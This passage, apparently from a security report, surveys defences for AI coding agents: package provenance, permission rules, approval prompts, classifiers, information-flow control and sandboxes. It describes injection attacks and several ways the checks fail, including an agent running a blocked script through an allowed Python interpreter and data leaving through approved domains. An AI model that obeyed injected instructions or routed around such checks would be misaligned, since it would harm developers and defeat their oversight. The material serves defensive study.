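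A thief who steals an ordinary publishing token from a laptop can upload a package but cannot produce matching provenance. In August 2026, a worm spread from keyv, a widely used JavaScript package. Endor Labs reports in *npm malware compromises keyv and cacheable with 500m weekly downloads* that the later infections typically came through stolen tokens and had no provenance. Developers therefore have good reason to hold back an update that lacks provenance when earlier versions had it. GitHub says the open-source community already investigates such cases.

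However, the first infected keyv packages had valid provenance. According to SC Media's *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm*, the attacker had taken over a GitHub account and put the malicious code into the real project, whose build system then signed the result. CloudSEK writes in its report on dforge-mcp: "Provenance attests where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest."

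Attackers got into the build system in different ways. The dforge-mcp attackers could already change the project's main branch, and they rewrote its release process to publish automatically. The TanStack attackers extracted an identity token from the memory of a build machine. In June, attackers using a maintainer's stolen account published more than 30 of Red Hat's npm packages from temporary branches. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* points out that protection on the main branch was irrelevant because the attackers never touched that branch.

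npm offers maintainers a further barrier called staged publishing. The build system can prepare a release, but a maintainer must approve it with a second login factor before anyone can install it. This should stop an attacker who controls only the repository or the build system. It is optional, and it does not help if the attacker can also approve releases as the maintainer.

#### The npm Trusted Publishing flaw

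Provenance also depends on npm linking each package to the right repository. In June 2026, Bloom Security reported that when a maintainer set up trusted publishing, npm recorded the repository's name and ignored the permanent number GitHub gives each repository. If the maintainer later renamed, moved or deleted the repository, somebody else could often claim the old name, and npm would accept their releases of the package.

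Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) reports that together they are downloaded more than a million times a month, an average of several hundred downloads per package. According to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026), the flaw affected only packages whose maintainers had set up trusted publishing but never used it, because npm took the permanent number into account after the first release. Bloom tested the attack only on its own packages and does not know whether anyone exploited the flaw.

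GitHub announced a fix on 2 October, almost four months after the report. A new trusted publishing setup now expires after 48 hours unless the project publishes through it, and the first release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. Bloom says npm's trusted publishing for GitLab, another code-hosting site, has the same weakness. Maintainers can protect themselves by checking that they still own every repository npm trusts, and by removing that trust before deleting a repository.

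A hijacked release would have had valid provenance naming the attacker's repository. Help Net Security advises users to check that the provenance record names the repository they expect. This check requires the project's current address, because the attacker's repository would have the project's former name and so would match old links.

Automatic rules that treat provenance as a sign of safety could also rate a hijacked release above the genuine ones. An exposed package had never been published through the affected setup, so the hijacked release might be its first with any provenance. It would be safer for the tool to hold any release whose provenance names a new repository until someone has checked the change.

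## Approval prompts and automatic checks on tool calls

Controls on installation determine which tools an agent can load. The next chance to stop an attack comes when the model asks to use one. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug described in an issue tracker, which the agent reads through a remote MCP server. Someone has added a line to the issue telling the agent to upload the project's settings file, which contains an API key, to an outside address for "diagnostics". If the model complies, its request still has to get past several checks. Products arrange them differently, but a common order is:

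1. The model returns a tool call, in this case a shell command that uploads the file.
2. If the organisation has written a hook for this event, the agent program runs it with the details of the call. The hook can block the call.
3. The agent program compares the call with its deny and allow rules. A deny rule stops the call, and an allow rule lets it run without a prompt.
4. If no rule applies, a person answers an approval prompt, or a classifier (here, a model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe) decides instead.
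5. The agent program runs the command. A call to an MCP tool goes to its server, and an organisation can put a gateway on that route to check the call again.
6. The result comes back, and some products scan it for injected instructions before the model reads it.

A hook is an ordinary program, so it can check things that a simple rule cannot, such as whether a code repository is public or where a symbolic link leads. It belongs in managed settings, where a project cannot change it.

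### How allow and deny rules match commands

A permission rule usually names a tool and a pattern for its arguments. For example, a developer can allow every shell command that starts with the name of the test program and deny every command that starts with the delete command.

These rules match a command's text, but the harm depends on what the process does. Many commands can delete the same file. An allowed program can also start other programs, and an interpreter such as Python runs whatever script it receives, so a rule that allows Python allows almost anything. In SymJack, the approved command mentioned only a video and a folder, but a link sent the file somewhere else.

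Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, measured how much such controls help. They ran six coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot, on 23 programming tasks with attacks planted in project files, tools or outside services. They switched one control on or off at a time, used the same model (GLM-5.2) throughout, and repeated each task ten times per setting. After each run, a program checked which parts of the task the agent completed and which of the attacker's goals it carried out. The figures are shares of those checks, not of whole runs. Each row uses different tasks, so the rows are not comparable.

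| Control | Attacker's goals reached, off → on | Task checks passed, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Command allowlist | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| Command denylist | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
| File path limits | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |
| MCP tool permissions | 82.2% → 54.2% | 73.3% → 73.9% |

The denylist did best, but this result comes from two tasks with attacks that did not adapt to the list, such as deleting a database table or copying a signing key. An attacker who knows the list can look for another command with the same effect. In gptme, an open-source agent whose built-in denylist is always on, attackers still achieved 40% of their goals.

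With Qwen Code's allowlist in place, the attacker could still achieve half of their goals. In one run, the allowlist rejected a malicious checking script, but the agent finished the legitimate tests and then ran the same script through the Python interpreter, which the list allowed. In another run, the agent completed the task without the script.

The results for file path limits show why restricting a process is stronger than matching text. In Codex, which enforces its limit with a sandbox around the running process, the share of goals reached fell from 100% to zero, while in Claude Code it stayed at 97.5%. Helper scripts did the forbidden writing in these tasks, and a rule that covers only the agent's own file tools probably does not apply to them.

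Developers also tend to write broad rules. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one allow rule for shell commands. It also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter, which it describes as almost the same thing. It is unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those who wrote rules.

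### How people respond to approval prompts

Coding agents typically ask for approval before running terminal commands, opening files outside the working folder or deleting things, according to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the research. Anthropic estimates that a developer may face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day.

Claude Code users approve 97% of approval prompts. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported 93%. A high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness, since most commands are harmless. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, but people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so this is weak evidence of how well they spot danger.

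In an experiment commissioned by Anthropic, 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue. The testers were not working on their own code, so developers who are may be more careful.

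Many users turn off approval prompts. Anthropic found that 62% had used the mode that skips permission checks or had clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

Even an attentive person may lack the information to judge a tool call. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites years of studies on security warnings and permissions, which found that a person's approval is a weak safeguard when they cannot fully judge the action. When Huang and colleagues tested their poisoned adding tool, Claude Code showed the user only a limited view of the call's arguments, where the stolen file contents would appear. Reading a settings file is routine, and so are many uploads, so a developer who sees a separate prompt for each might approve both and miss the theft.

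### Automatic approval in Claude Code

Anthropic introduced auto mode as a preview in March 2026, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August. Anthropic says auto mode immediately runs tools that only read or search, as well as edits to files inside the project. It sends shell commands, web requests, MCP calls and edits elsewhere to a classifier unless a narrow allow rule covers them. It ignores broad allow rules, such as one that allows every Python command, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier.

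The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a one-word answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags a call, the second examines the same material with step-by-step reasoning.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. In the example, it would receive a request to fix a bug and a command that uploads a settings file to an unknown address. It would not receive the injected line in the issue or any argument from the agent that the upload is necessary. But the classifier sometimes lacks context. If the agent cancels a particular job, the classifier cannot tell whether the job's name came from a search result or the agent made it up.

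When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person for approval, or stops if nobody is there to ask.

#### False refusals and false approvals

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Error measured | First stage only | Both stages |
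|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data thefts | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false refusals but increases false approvals. At a false refusal rate of 0.4% per call, a session with 200 tool calls would have about a 55% chance of at least one false refusal if the errors were independent. The agent usually only has to retry after a false refusal.

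The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated an earlier user message as consent. A user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

Later tests gave very different miss rates. In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands and the testers missed 86.4%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, which cut its miss rate on those attacks from 12% to 7%.

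Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports much worse results from an independent test, in which auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions in 128 server and deployment management scenarios where it was unclear what the user had authorised. Many risky changes were edits to files inside the project, which the classifier doesn't check. Such an edit can do harm without another tool call, for example if a deployment service automatically applies the file's contents.

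The difference between 11% and 81% probably comes largely from the difficulty of the cases. A clearly dangerous command is easier to catch than a plausible one that goes slightly beyond the request. Anthropic says auto mode is a large improvement for people who would otherwise skip all checks, but arguably a step backwards for those who review every action carefully. It recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

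#### Protection against injected instructions

Auto mode also scans tool results for injected instructions and adds a warning before Claude reads a suspicious result. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without auto mode, so this test is better evidence of the models' resistance to injection than of the classifier's effectiveness.

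The effect of automatic review was clearer in Codex. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the attacks succeeded in 19.03% of attempts when the agent had full access and in 5.83% when Codex's automatic reviewer was on. OpenAI has since released a new version of that reviewer.

Zhu and colleagues found that a reviewer's value depends heavily on the agent it is used with. They had the same small model, Qwen3.8-27B, answer the permission requests of all six agents. On average, attackers reached 29.2% of their goals with the reviewer and 95.6% when the agents skipped approval. With the reviewer, attackers reached 81.7% of their goals against Codex and none against Qwen Code, but Qwen Code's share of completed task checks fell from 94.6% to 50.0%. The agents probably send different actions for review.

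### Gateways between agents and MCP servers

An MCP gateway is a program that relays messages between agents and approved MCP servers. An organisation can use one to apply the same checks to several agents.

A gateway can store a hash of each approved tool description, check later versions against it, and withhold the tool if the description has changed. Shaikh and Montaruli found this comparison missing from agent frameworks.

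A gateway can also remove tools the task does not need from the list the agent receives. This is more useful than blocking calls to those tools because it also keeps their descriptions out of the model's context, which guards against implicit poisoning.

Zhu and colleagues' test of MCP permissions is the closest measurement, though it used controls built into the agents rather than a separate gateway. Allowing only approved tools, with stricter approval in some products, cut the share of attacker goals achieved from 82.2% to 54.2% without reducing the work completed. Some of the remaining attacks succeeded because an approved tool could change protected data, so a list of approved tools still allows whatever damage its most powerful tool can do.

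Finally, a gateway can record who called which tool, when and with what arguments. This log can show which machines used a server after it became malicious, though it does not stop an attack. If the gateway runs on another computer, a malicious program on the developer's machine cannot easily alter the log. The log needs protection because arguments can contain secrets.

Gateways handle only MCP traffic, so the upload in the example would bypass the gateway because it is a shell command. A project can also bring its own MCP server, and the agent will connect to it directly unless managed settings forbid this. There is little direct evidence on how well many of these defences work. A review by Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 stated links between a safeguard and an attack, but researchers had directly tested only 278 of them.

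### Information-flow control

The checks described so far mostly judge one call at a time. Information-flow control also tracks which data has influenced the agent. As *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes it, every piece of data carries two labels, one marking it as trusted or untrusted and the other as public or secret. Data derived from several pieces takes the more restrictive label of each kind, so anything derived from both trusted and untrusted text is untrusted.

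The attack from the start of this section would go as follows:

| Step | Label of the new data | Label of the agent's context | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer asks for a bug fix | Trusted, public | Trusted, public | – |
| The agent reads the issue | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, public | Allowed |
| The agent reads the settings file | Trusted, secret | Untrusted, secret | Allowed |
| The agent requests the upload | – | Untrusted, secret | Blocked, or passed to a person |

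Under this rule, an agent that has been influenced by untrusted data may not send secrets to anyone who is not entitled to read them. Rewording an injected instruction does not help the attacker, because the check does not depend on recognising the instruction. The rule would allow an upload that the developer requested if the agent had read only trusted data.

A harmless issue affects the labels in the same way as a malicious one. As the agent reads more, its context accumulates restrictive labels and the rules block more legitimate work, a problem known as label creep.

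#### CaMeL and FIDES

Two systems from 2025 try to limit label creep by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses actions. In CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, one model writes the plan from the user's request alone, and a second model that cannot act processes untrusted data. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), an interpreter tracks how values depend on one another and checks the policy at each tool call. In FIDES, by Costa and colleagues, the planning model receives a placeholder for each untrusted result. It can open the placeholder to read the text, but its context then becomes untrusted.

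Both systems reduce task success. Kolluri and colleagues report a drop of up to 30% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-type tasks such as banking and travel booking. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger drop for CaMeL, which completed 30.9% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 61.9% for an undefended agent. That test allowed CaMeL fewer retries than usual, and CaMeL's original paper reports about 35%.

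Kolluri and colleagues argue that these comparisons are unfair because the defended agent gets no human help, while the undefended one runs every action without asking. They count approval prompts instead. Basic information-flow control needed up to 1.5 times fewer prompts with no loss of task success, and an agent that planned around the rules needed up to 1.9 times fewer. Their agent can also ask the user to vouch for a document. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. This reduces approval fatigue but makes that one decision more important.

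#### Lost success on coding tasks

Such defences are harder to apply to programming than to office work, because an agent cannot plan a bug fix before it has looked at the bug. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) tested a two-agent design on 180 real bugs with GPT-5.2. One agent reads the untrusted bug report and passes on only fixed-format data, such as the type of bug, file numbers and line numbers. The other agent writes the fix without ever receiving the report's wording.

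Hu and colleagues let somewhat more information through. In Twin Agent, one agent reads the report and sends hints of at most 100 characters to a second agent that can edit files and run commands. A detector screens each hint. They tested Twin Agent on 232 bugs, also with GPT-5.2, and compared it with a strict version that passes on no information.

| Defence | Bugs fixed, without → with defence | Attack success rate, without → with defence |
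|---|---|---|
| Fixed-format data | 68.3% → 45.0% | 98.9% → 0% |
| Strict separation | 61.2% → 0% | 97.0% → 0% |
| Short hints (Twin Agent) | 61.2% → 62.5% | 97.0% → 0% |

Short hints preserved the agent's usefulness but roughly doubled the cost per bug. The security claim is weaker than for the other two because it assumes that short injections are too weak to fool a strong model. When Hu and colleagues built an attack specifically for Twin Agent, it succeeded on 11 of 232 bugs (4.7%). None of the 11 attacks succeeded again when repeated five times, so luck played a part, but an attacker can also try repeatedly.

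#### Tracking influence

Systems can't easily tell which data influenced a model's output. A system can assume that everything in the context did, which is safe but causes label creep, or it can try to estimate the influence. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested FIDES on a set of known data flows. About half of its alarms were correct, and it found 54% of the real flows. The paper's own tracker scored above 90% on both measures, but the test set also came from the paper, and the two systems did about equally well on older benchmarks.

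Dividing work among several agents can slow label creep. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated teams of agents without using a language model. Labels spread less when only a few agents had the sensitive tools. They also spread less when the team had more agents, although the number of connections to monitor could then grow with the square of the team's size. Some loss remained in every layout, and the researchers conclude that such systems also need a safe way to remove labels. If a person has to remove them, approval prompts return, though probably fewer of them.

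### What these checks do not cover

Research on information-flow control mostly assumes that data may be malicious but tools can be trusted. Kolluri and colleagues explicitly treat the tools' code as trusted. Twin Agent treats only the bug report as untrusted. Its agent that runs commands reads their output directly, so text printed by a malicious package would reach that agent without passing through the hint limit.

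All the checks in this section cover only calls that go through the agent. A local MCP server can read a developer's SSH keys without a tool call, so rules, approval prompts and gateway logs would miss it. The tampered Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace likewise sent its data as soon as the editor loaded the extension.

Malicious code can still run after a check has worked correctly. A developer or classifier may reasonably approve a command that runs the project's tests. If the tests import a malicious package, the package's code runs with whatever access the test process has, and the agent may receive only a report that the tests passed. Limiting the damage at that point requires restrictions that the operating system enforces on the process.

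## Sandboxes for agents and their tools

A sandbox limits what a program can reach while it runs, so it still helps after a developer has approved a harmful command or a classifier has missed one. But it contains only the programs that run inside it, and several coding agents sandbox shell commands but not other parts of the toolchain.

### Files, processes and network

A sandbox has to control which files a program can read and change, which network addresses it can contact, and which other programs it can start or send commands to.

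If a sandbox restricts file access but leaves the network open, a malicious test script can still read the project, because tests need to, and send the source code and any passwords in it to the attacker. If the sandbox also lets the script read the home folder, as many do, the script can send any SSH keys stored there too.

If the sandbox instead blocks the network but allows changes to files, the script cannot send anything itself. It can still add a line to the file the terminal runs whenever it opens. The next time the developer opens a terminal, that line runs outside the sandbox with network access. Anthropic cites both routes as the reason a sandbox needs both limits. Claude Code's sandbox also blocks changes to the agent's own settings files, even inside the project folder, because a command that could edit them could add a hook or an MCP server that runs outside the sandbox.

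The limits have to cover every program that a command starts, or a script could pass the forbidden work to a second program. They also have to cover requests to programs already running outside the sandbox. On a Mac, for example, Claude Code's sandbox blocks Apple Events, the messages one application uses to control another, because a sandboxed command could use them to launch a program outside the sandbox. Docker, the most common program for running containers, poses a similar risk. Anthropic warns that a command with access to Docker's background service effectively has access to the whole machine.

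### Four ways to build a sandbox

The main sandbox designs differ in how much they share with the developer's machine (the host). Researchers have found flaws that let code escape from several kinds of sandbox, so all sandboxes need regular updates.

#### Operating-system restrictions

The agent program can start a command with restrictions that the kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces. macOS has a built-in framework for this called Seatbelt. On Linux, agent products combine several tools. Bubblewrap gives a program a restricted view of the file system and can cut it off from the network, Landlock limits which files a program can open, and seccomp blocks chosen requests to the kernel. Claude Code uses Bubblewrap with an optional seccomp filter, Codex uses Bubblewrap and seccomp, and Cursor uses Landlock with Bubblewrap as a fallback.

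The restricted program shares the host's kernel, the developer's account and the real project files, so there is nothing to copy and little to set up. The main drawback is that some tools stop working. This design does not protect against programs that the agent starts without the restrictions.

#### Containers

A container gives its programs their own file system and network settings but normally shares a kernel with software outside it. A dev container is a container managed by a code editor, which makes the project folder available inside it. The agent also runs inside, along with its file tools, MCP servers and hooks.

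Somebody has to build the container image and keep it up to date. The container's protection also depends on what the developer lets into it. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns that if Codex runs in a dev container with its own sandbox switched off, a malicious project can steal anything available inside, including Codex's login. Developers sometimes have to switch the sandbox off because it may not start in a container. An outbound firewall reduces the risk, and Anthropic and OpenAI include one in their example dev containers.

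#### Small virtual machines

A virtual machine has its own kernel, which makes it harder for a program inside it to attack the host's kernel. MicroVMs are small virtual machines that start faster than full ones. According to Anthropic, the free product Docker Sandboxes can run Claude Code in a microVM with its own Docker service, so the agent can build containers without touching the host's Docker. Docker's *Default security posture* states that the product blocks most outbound connections unless a rule allows the destination.

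The microVM still shares the project folder with the host, through a sync that Microsoft describes as copying changes in both directions. A malicious tool in the microVM could therefore alter a build script, which the developer might then run on the host. The microVM also uses extra memory and needs its own copies of the developer's tools.

#### Remote workspaces

A remote workspace runs the agent on someone else's computer, so a malicious tool cannot reach the developer's laptop directly. It can still reach the source code and any accounts the developer connects. The changed code also comes back for the developer to run.

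In June 2026, GitHub charged by the second for its cloud sandboxes. At those prices, an hour with 8 gigabytes of memory would cost about 17 cents.

OpenAI's cloud version of Codex works in two phases. The setup phase installs the project's dependencies and can use the network and any secrets the developer has configured. OpenAI then removes the secrets, and the agent works offline by default. This protects the secrets from injected instructions that the agent reads later, but a malicious package that runs during setup would have access to both the secrets and the network.

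### Defaults in four products

The table shows what shell commands can reach by default when the sandbox is on. The Codex row is based on OpenAI's documentation from June 2026, and the other rows are based on documentation from November.

| Product | On by default | Writable | Readable | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | Working folder, temporary folder | Nearly the whole disk | No approved addresses, asks about each new one |
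| Codex | Yes | Workspace, temporary folders | Nearly the whole disk | Off |
| Cursor | Yes, in its recommended mode | Workspace, temporary folders | Nearly the whole disk | A built-in list of approved domains |
| Copilot CLI | No | Working folder, temporary folders, Git data, some caches | The repository, system files, developer-tool folders | Internet open |

Claude Code, Codex and Cursor let commands read almost everything, so they depend on network limits to prevent data theft. Cursor's *sandbox.json reference* states that SSH keys are always readable under the default setting. Since October 2026, Cursor has offered a stricter setting that limits sandboxed commands to the workspace, system files and any folders the user adds. Claude Code has a comparable option.

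Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent, makes the opposite choice. Its sandbox does not open the whole home directory, but it allows outbound internet access, according to GitHub's *Using local sandboxing*. GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings* says sandboxed commands can also read package-manager settings, including the tokens stored there. A malicious install script could therefore read a publishing token and send it to any server. Both settings are adjustable. GitHub also lists a repository's whole .git folder as writable, which includes the scripts Git runs automatically, for example before a commit. The other three products protect those scripts.

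#### When a command fails in the sandbox

If a component required for sandboxing is missing, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed unless the user or an administrator has configured it to stop instead. It also runs them unsandboxed on Windows outside the Windows Subsystem for Linux. Copilot does not run a command if the operating system cannot enforce the sandbox policy.

All four products can also rerun a blocked command with more access, normally after a person or an automatic reviewer approves. In Claude Code, an existing allow rule that matches the command also approves the retry, so the command can run outside the sandbox without a new prompt. Claude Code and Copilot let administrators turn off these retries.

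#### Settings in the project

A repository can include its own sandbox settings. In Cursor, a project's settings file can add approved addresses, and it overrides the developer's choice of which files commands can read. A malicious project could therefore undo a stricter read setting unless a team administrator has enforced it. Claude Code never lets a project switch off the file limits, and some of the developer's own settings also stop a project from overriding a particular restriction. To block a project's other attempts to loosen the sandbox, an administrator, or the developer through a startup option, has to make the sandbox mandatory, for example by preventing commands from being retried outside it. Organisations that rely on a sandbox should set it centrally.

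### Which parts of the toolchain run inside

Anthropic lists what its shell sandbox leaves out. Command hooks, local MCP servers and plugin monitors all run with the developer's full access. The agent's tools for reading and editing files are also outside, where permission rules apply instead. Other vendors give less detail:

| Part | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor | Copilot CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
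| Shell commands | Inside | Inside | Inside where possible | Inside |
| Local MCP servers | Outside | Probably outside | Outside | Inside |
| Hooks | Outside | Probably outside | Probably outside | Unclear |
| Editor extensions | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |

The "probably" entries are inferences from how the vendors define their sandboxes. OpenAI says its sandbox applies to commands that the model generates, but Codex starts hooks and MCP servers from its configuration. Cursor's *Run Modes* describes a sandbox for shell commands only. Cursor sends MCP tool calls that the user has not already allowed to a classifier, but the classifier does not restrict what the server does on the machine between calls.

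What a sandbox covers can also change quickly. When GitHub (2026) released a public preview of Copilot's local sandbox in June, it focused on shell commands. By November, the command-line version also ran MCP servers and language servers (programs that analyse code for an editor) in the sandbox by default. Its built-in file tools are a weaker point because, according to *GitHub Copilot Sandboxing*, Copilot's own software enforces the same policy on them, rather than the operating system.

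VS Code, Microsoft's editor, leaves more to the user. awesome-ai-radar's *VS Code 1.112 Ships MCP Server Sandboxing and Expanded Agent Autonomy* reports that users on macOS and Linux have been able to sandbox local MCP servers individually since March 2026. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* lists the editor's sandbox for agent commands as a preview on those systems.

#### Editor extensions

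An agent's sandbox does not cover editor extensions, because the editor loads them. A sandbox around Claude's shell commands would not have stopped the tampered Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace. In response to that attack, the consultancy Thoughtworks advised companies to put boundaries around the editor as well as the agent's commands.

A dev container or remote workspace only partly isolates extensions from the developer's machine. VS Code runs many extensions inside the container, but it runs some, such as those that only change the interface, on the developer's own machine. An extension's publisher declares where it should run, so a malicious publisher can request that it run on the developer's machine.

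#### Putting the whole agent inside

A developer can sandbox MCP servers and hooks by running the entire agent in a container or virtual machine. Anthropic also offers its sandbox software as a separate program, still a research preview, that can sandbox all of Claude Code or a single MCP server.

Running the whole agent in a sandbox creates a new problem, because Claude Code needs to write to its own configuration folder. A malicious tool inside the sandbox could use that access to plant a hook, which would run without restrictions if the developer next started Claude Code outside the sandbox. Anthropic advises users to block changes to the files in that folder that Claude Code loads its configuration from.

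### A malicious MCP server in five set-ups

Suppose a developer installs a local MCP server that converts dates. When the session starts, without any tool call, the server tries to read the developer's SSH key, send it to an attacker and install a startup item, a file that makes the operating system run the attacker's program at every login.

In the third and fourth rows, the server can read the whole disk but write only to the project and a temporary folder.

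| Set-up | Reads the key | Sends the key out | Installs the startup item |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sandbox | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Only the agent's shell sandboxed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Server sandboxed too, internet open | Yes | Yes | No |
| Server sandboxed, approved addresses only | Yes | Not directly to the attacker | No |
| As above, with the home folder unreadable | No | No | No |

The second row has the same results as the first because the agent program starts the server directly rather than through the shell. A developer who turns on Claude Code's sandbox is in this position and may wrongly believe that the sandbox covers the server.

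Copilot's defaults fall between the third row and the fifth. The server could not read the SSH key or install the startup item, but it could send out the project's source code and any registry tokens it could read.

Even in the last set-up, the server can do harm in two ways. It can change files in the project, for example by adding code to a build script that the developer later runs outside the sandbox. It can also misuse its connection to the agent, which has to stay open for the tool to work. In the fourth set-up, it could return the key in a tool result, with instructions telling the model to include it in a web request. Claude Code's own web tool runs outside the sandbox and does not follow the sandbox's list of approved domains, so the request could go out if the permission rules allowed it. This works only if the model follows the instructions, so it is less reliable than sending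 the key directly.

### How data leaves through an approved address

A list of approved addresses blocks the attacker's own server, but many useful sites let anyone store data. If the list includes github.com, a malicious program can upload files to a repository there, as the Nx malware did. Cursor's rules match only the domain or network address, so they cannot allow one GitHub repository and block another.

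Cursor's default list has 98 entries. Most belong to package registries and programming languages, but it also includes github.com, gitlab.com and all of googleapis.com, which covers Google's cloud storage. According to a reply in the Cursor forum thread *Auto-Run network access `sandbox.json + Defaults` seems to not be working*, a command that asks for network access can need approval even if its domain is on the list.

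By default, Claude Code's network filter allows or blocks connections based on the site name that the program supplies, without reading the encrypted traffic. Anthropic warns that a program may therefore be able to reach other sites by giving an approved name. On Windows, Copilot's address rules work only if programs follow the proxy settings, which a malicious program can ignore.

A program can also leak data through domain name lookups by putting stolen text into the name it looks up. Docker's sandbox applies its network rules to these lookups, which limits such leaks, whether or not that was the purpose.

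In its account of running Codex safely, OpenAI says it uses a managed list for its own staff that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. An organisation with a private package registry can shorten its list by letting the sandbox reach that registry but no public ones. The agent can then still install packages, but a malicious package has fewer places to send data. The registry should also refuse uploads from the sandbox.

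### Prompts, blocked attacks and broken tools

Sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal testing, according to TrueFoundry, a company that sells security for AI agents. The figure measures convenience rather than attacks stopped, but it may still matter for security because fewer prompts should reduce approval fatigue.

The best evidence on blocked attacks comes from Zhu and colleagues' test of file limits, in which Codex's sandbox kept helper scripts from achieving any of the attacker's goals. This result supports using operating-system limits on the programs that a command starts. It provides little evidence about MCP servers or extensions that run outside the sandbox.

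Sandboxes also break some ordinary tools. Anthropic's list for Claude Code includes Docker, most database drivers, Git over SSH on a Mac, and a file-watching program used by the Jest testing tool. In the Cursor forum thread *Limit auto-sandbox commands*, a user complained that .NET commands kept timing out or hitting permission errors. That left the user to either allow everything or approve each command.

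The maintainer of copilot_here, a tool that runs Copilot in a container, has stopped developing it. In NuGet's *copilot_here 2026.10.8.1*, he recommends GitHub's built-in sandbox to most users because it works with the tools already on their machines, but says a container can still be useful as a boundary around the entire agent.

When a tool doesn't work inside the sandbox, developers often let it run outside, which can greatly weaken the sandbox's protection. In Claude Code, such a command runs with the developer's full access. If a developer exempts Docker Compose, which starts containers from a settings file in the project, an agent misled by injected text could rewrite that file and then run Compose outside the sandbox. A microVM with its own Docker service avoids the need for this exemption.

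## Protecting credentials and recovering from a compromise

A sandbox makes it harder for a malicious tool to reach a developer's credentials, but a coding agent needs some of them, such as a GitHub token to push code or a login to query a database. Editor extensions run outside the agent's sandbox and can often read far more. If a malicious tool steals a credential, the damage depends on what the credential gives access to, how long it works and how soon someone replaces it.

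### From one machine to many

A service that receives a valid token usually accepts it, whoever sends it. A thief can therefore leave the laptop behind and work from anywhere with the developer's rights. VPNCentral's *Compromised Nx Console extension stole developer and cloud secrets* describes how much one machine can yield. The malicious version of Nx Console ran when a developer opened a workspace, and it put GitHub tokens, npm credentials, cloud secrets and SSH keys at risk. Other recent campaigns sought much the same things:

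| Credential | What a thief can do with it | Campaigns that sought it |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub token | Read private code, and change it if the token allows | Nx packages, Nx Console |
| npm token | Publish infected versions of the developer's packages | Nx packages, SANDWORM_MODE, Nx Console |
| Cloud credential | Read stored data, start or change services | SANDWORM_MODE, Nx Console |
| SSH key | Log in to servers and code-hosting sites | SANDWORM_MODE, Nx Console |
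| Wallet key | Move the owner's cryptocurrency | PromptMink |
| AI service key | Run models at the owner's expense, sometimes read stored files | UNC6780 |

Attackers use stolen credentials quickly. Thoughtworks cites research by Wiz on TeamPCP, a group that attacked developer tools including Trivy, a security scanner, and LiteLLM, a gateway to language models. In each case, attackers used the stolen credentials within hours and then explored the victims' cloud accounts. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes other attackers who automate the search for credentials, using an agent framework called ARTEX to look on GitHub for the secrets of OAuth applications. OAuth lets an application act on an account with a token instead of the user's password. The attackers' agents then act inside the victim organisation as the application.

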